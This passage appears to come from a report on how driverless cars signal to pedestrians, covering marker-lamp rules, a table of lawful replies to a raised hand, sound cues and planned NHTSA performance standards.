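Regulators have made more progress on lamps that show a car is driving itself. Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise marker lamps, and the standards bodies ISO and SAE have published guidance. China has drafted a national standard for such lamps but has not yet adopted it. Of the countries in the review, only Singapore has a law specific to autonomous vehicles that lets officials set requirements for external signals, and that law covers trials.

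A marker lamp is a status message about who is driving. Pedestrians who see it could know not to look for a driver's nod, which would reduce the searching recorded in the ghost-driver study. The lamp doesn't show whether the car has noticed anybody or will stop. It could also make driverless cars easier to exploit, since people who step out to make a car brake could identify them.

### Which replies would be lawful today?

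The table applies these rules to the replies discussed earlier. It follows the review's summary of the law, and a regulator could judge a particular design differently.

| Reply to a raised hand | Position under the lighting rules |
|---|---|
| Braking early and stopping short | No obstacle, and the brake lamps work as usual |
| A spoken "stopping for you" | Outside the lamp rules, though noise rules may apply |
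| A message on the pedestrian's phone | Outside the lamp rules |
| STOPPING on a lit panel | Depends on the panel's colour, position, brightness and switching |
| A light that tracks the pedestrian | Doubtful, because its pattern keeps changing |
| A white symbol projected onto the road | The UN rule allows the colour, but the shape is unsettled |
| A green projected crosswalk | Not allowed under the UN rule |
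| A turquoise marker lamp | Needs approval, and isn't a reply |

Waymo's cars display coloured icons on their roofs on American streets, but that doesn't settle whether the same display could lawfully flash in reply to a gesture, or whether a larger one on the front of the car would be acceptable. For now, the safest lawful way for a car to reply is through its movement, although a pedestrian can't tell from this whether the car is refusing a request or has failed to notice it.

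Sound is the most promising way to fill that gap without waiting for new lamp rules. Waymo's cars already use it to communicate with emergency workers and to guide passengers with low vision. A short tone could acknowledge a pedestrian's raised hand, while the car's movement showed whether it was yielding. But everyone on the pavement would hear the tone, it wouldn't help deaf pedestrians, and a street full of cars sounding tones at every wave would be unpleasant.

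According to Tsipursky, NHTSA announced in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. Such standards could improve communication without specifying a display, because they can test what a vehicle does. For example, an examiner could stop a car with a hand signal, have a bus drive between them and check that the car stayed stopped. The examiner could also stand at an unmarked crossing in ordinary clothes, raise a hand and record whether the car slowed.
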